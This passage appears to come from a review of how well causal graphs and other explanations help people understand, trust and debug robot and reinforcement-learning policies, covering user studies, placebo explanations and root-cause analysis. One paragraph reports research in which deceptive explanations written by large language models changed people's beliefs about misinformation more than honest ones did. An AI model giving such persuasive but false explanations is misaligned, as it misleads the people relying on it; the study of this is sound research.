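In the study of summaries, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new method and 3.1 with the baseline. The new method showed them a table of who did which task and a list of rules about order, which the program had produced from the Hasse diagrams, instead of the diagrams themselves. The baseline showed several flowcharts side by side, so some of the gain may come from the difference in format. Participants rated the new summaries as more complete, but their ratings on the other six scales, including understanding and trust, did not differ significantly.

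In the study of answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions, 21 people did significantly better with the new method than with the baseline on all three types and rated it higher on all seven scales. The baseline left out tasks whose order was uncertain, and people had to predict which tasks might occur. The study shows that this missing information is useful, but the method reports only the order of tasks, so the study doesn't show that people learned what caused what.

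### Learning from a robot's mistakes

Causal graphs also need to be compared with simpler ways of teaching people a policy. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught 39 people the policies of two simulated robots in small grid worlds. Everyone watched demonstrations and took short tests with feedback. In these tests, one group only predicted the robot's route, a second group also explained its reasoning, and a third group first found and corrected the error in a wrong route.

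The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. When 30 of the participants returned a day or so later, the two groups that had written explanations gave slightly more correct answers than before, while the other group gave slightly fewer. Chance could easily produce such a difference (p = 0.59), though the abstract presents it as better retention.

The design of Narayan's study is better than its result. Narayan disguised the scenery, for example by showing mud as yellow squares, so that people couldn't rely on common sense. The score recorded how much reward a wrong route would lose, which separates small errors from large ones. And none of the studies of causal explanations above tested people again later.

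### Trust in a neat graph

One expert in the CausalXRL study was puzzled by a loop in which blue Heavies and blue Ranged units each reduced the other. After the experimenter explained the loop as a trade-off, the expert called it clear and valid. But both arrows in the loop were among those that failed the 99% threshold, and Zhang and colleagues regard such arrows as less stable. The expert may have been right, but the experimenter's explanation was persuasive without adding any evidence for the arrows.

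People can trust an explanation that contains no information. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband et al., 2019) studied a program that recommends food. The study divided 30 people into groups that received no explanation, a real one or an empty one. It found that empty explanations could produce levels of trust similar to real ones. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the two.

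Appearance can also count against a correct explanation. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, even though they had seen how well the classifier did. A correct but messy graph might likewise lead people to underestimate a policy.

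Something similar seems to apply to physical robots. In *A tale of two explanations* (2019), Edmonds and colleagues studied a robot that opens medicine bottles. Live displays of the robot's internal decisions increased trust more than written summaries did. But the explanations that increased trust most did not necessarily come from the parts of the model that contributed most to its performance.

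Turning a graph into fluent English may make a wrong explanation more convincing. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of both their understanding and their trust, and trust rose most in people who felt they understood more. Those ratings could rise just as much if the text were persuasive but wrong. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), deceptive explanations changed people's minds about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

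However, *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that false explanations reduced trust when people ranked a language model's responses against one another. It may therefore be safer to show an engineer two rival graphs than one.

### What a placebo would control for

Believing that an AI is helping can change the result of a study. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) found that people credited a system with improving their performance although it did nothing. *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, a report from the Finnish research centre FCAI, adds that the belief can also improve actual performance. Robin Welsch, a researcher quoted in the report, warns that many studies may have favoured AI systems for this reason.

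A placebo explanation would look like the real one but contain no useful information. For a warehouse robot, it could be a tidy diagram with arrows from "sensors" to "policy" to "action", and a sentence stating that the robot halted because its policy selected a halt. Suppose a study gave these results:

| Condition | Correct predictions | Average trust out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 3.3 |
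| Placebo | 60% | 4.1 |
| Real graph | 70% | 4.2 |

The graph's content accounts for 10 percentage points of the gain and almost none of the rise in trust. Without the placebo group, the researchers would credit the graph with a gain of 20 points and a large rise in trust. To detect a difference between 60% and 70%, they would need about 350 independent answers in each group, compared with the eight per condition in the CausalXRL study.

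A diagram with shuffled arrows would be a poor substitute, because it could mislead people and make the real graph look better than it is. It can still test whether people notice that the arrows are wrong. If they trust the shuffled graph as much as the real one, their trust doesn't depend on whether the arrows are right. A placebo also can't show that causal information is better than other information, so researchers need a comparison like the one with relevant variables in the 2019 StarCraft study.

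What people do with an explanation is better evidence than whether they like it. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave an agent feedback and then saw examples of its new behaviour. Those who saw strong contrasts were not significantly more satisfied than those who saw random examples (4.90 against 4.61), but they handed the task to the trained agent most often, and their agents had the highest final scores.

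### Is an imperfect graph good enough for debugging?

A defender of these methods could reply that an engineer with a faulty robot needs only a good list of possible causes, not a true graph. Madumal and colleagues similarly say that their equations can be "approximate but still useful for explanation".

The reply is right as long as someone tests the suspects. Suppose a fault has 20 possible causes and each takes an hour to check. In random order, the engineer finds the right one after 10.5 hours on average. Now suppose a graph picks out four suspects, and the real cause is among them 80% of the time. The average falls to

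0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × (4 + 8.5) = 4.5 hours,

even though at least three of the four suspects are always innocent. If the graph's list contained the real cause only 20% of the time, it would be no better than a random choice, and the average would be 10.5 hours again.

In this example, a false arrow wastes an hour, while a missing one can leave the fault undiscovered until everything on the list has been checked. For debugging, it therefore makes sense to keep weak arrows that a careful scientist would remove. The graph must also describe the version of the policy that failed.

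The biggest risk is that the log doesn't contain the cause. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) tested several fault-finding methods on 52 cases from the light tunnel in the Causal Chambers. With the root cause in the data, one existing method scored 100% and another 90%. When the researchers hid the root cause, the first method's score fell by 50 points and the second's by 21. The paper's own method scored 88% with the root cause in the data and 87% with it hidden, but only 63% on the cases with several root causes.

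In the hidden condition, the correct answer is the set of variables that the hidden cause affects directly, so even a perfect score doesn't mean the method has identified the cause itself. For example, if a weak battery disturbed a robot's camera and wheel motors and nobody had logged the voltage, the best possible result would point to the camera and the motors. An engineer might guess from this that the two share a power supply, measure the voltage and find the fault. An accident investigator who relied on the graph alone would blame the camera and the motors, even though both were working properly.
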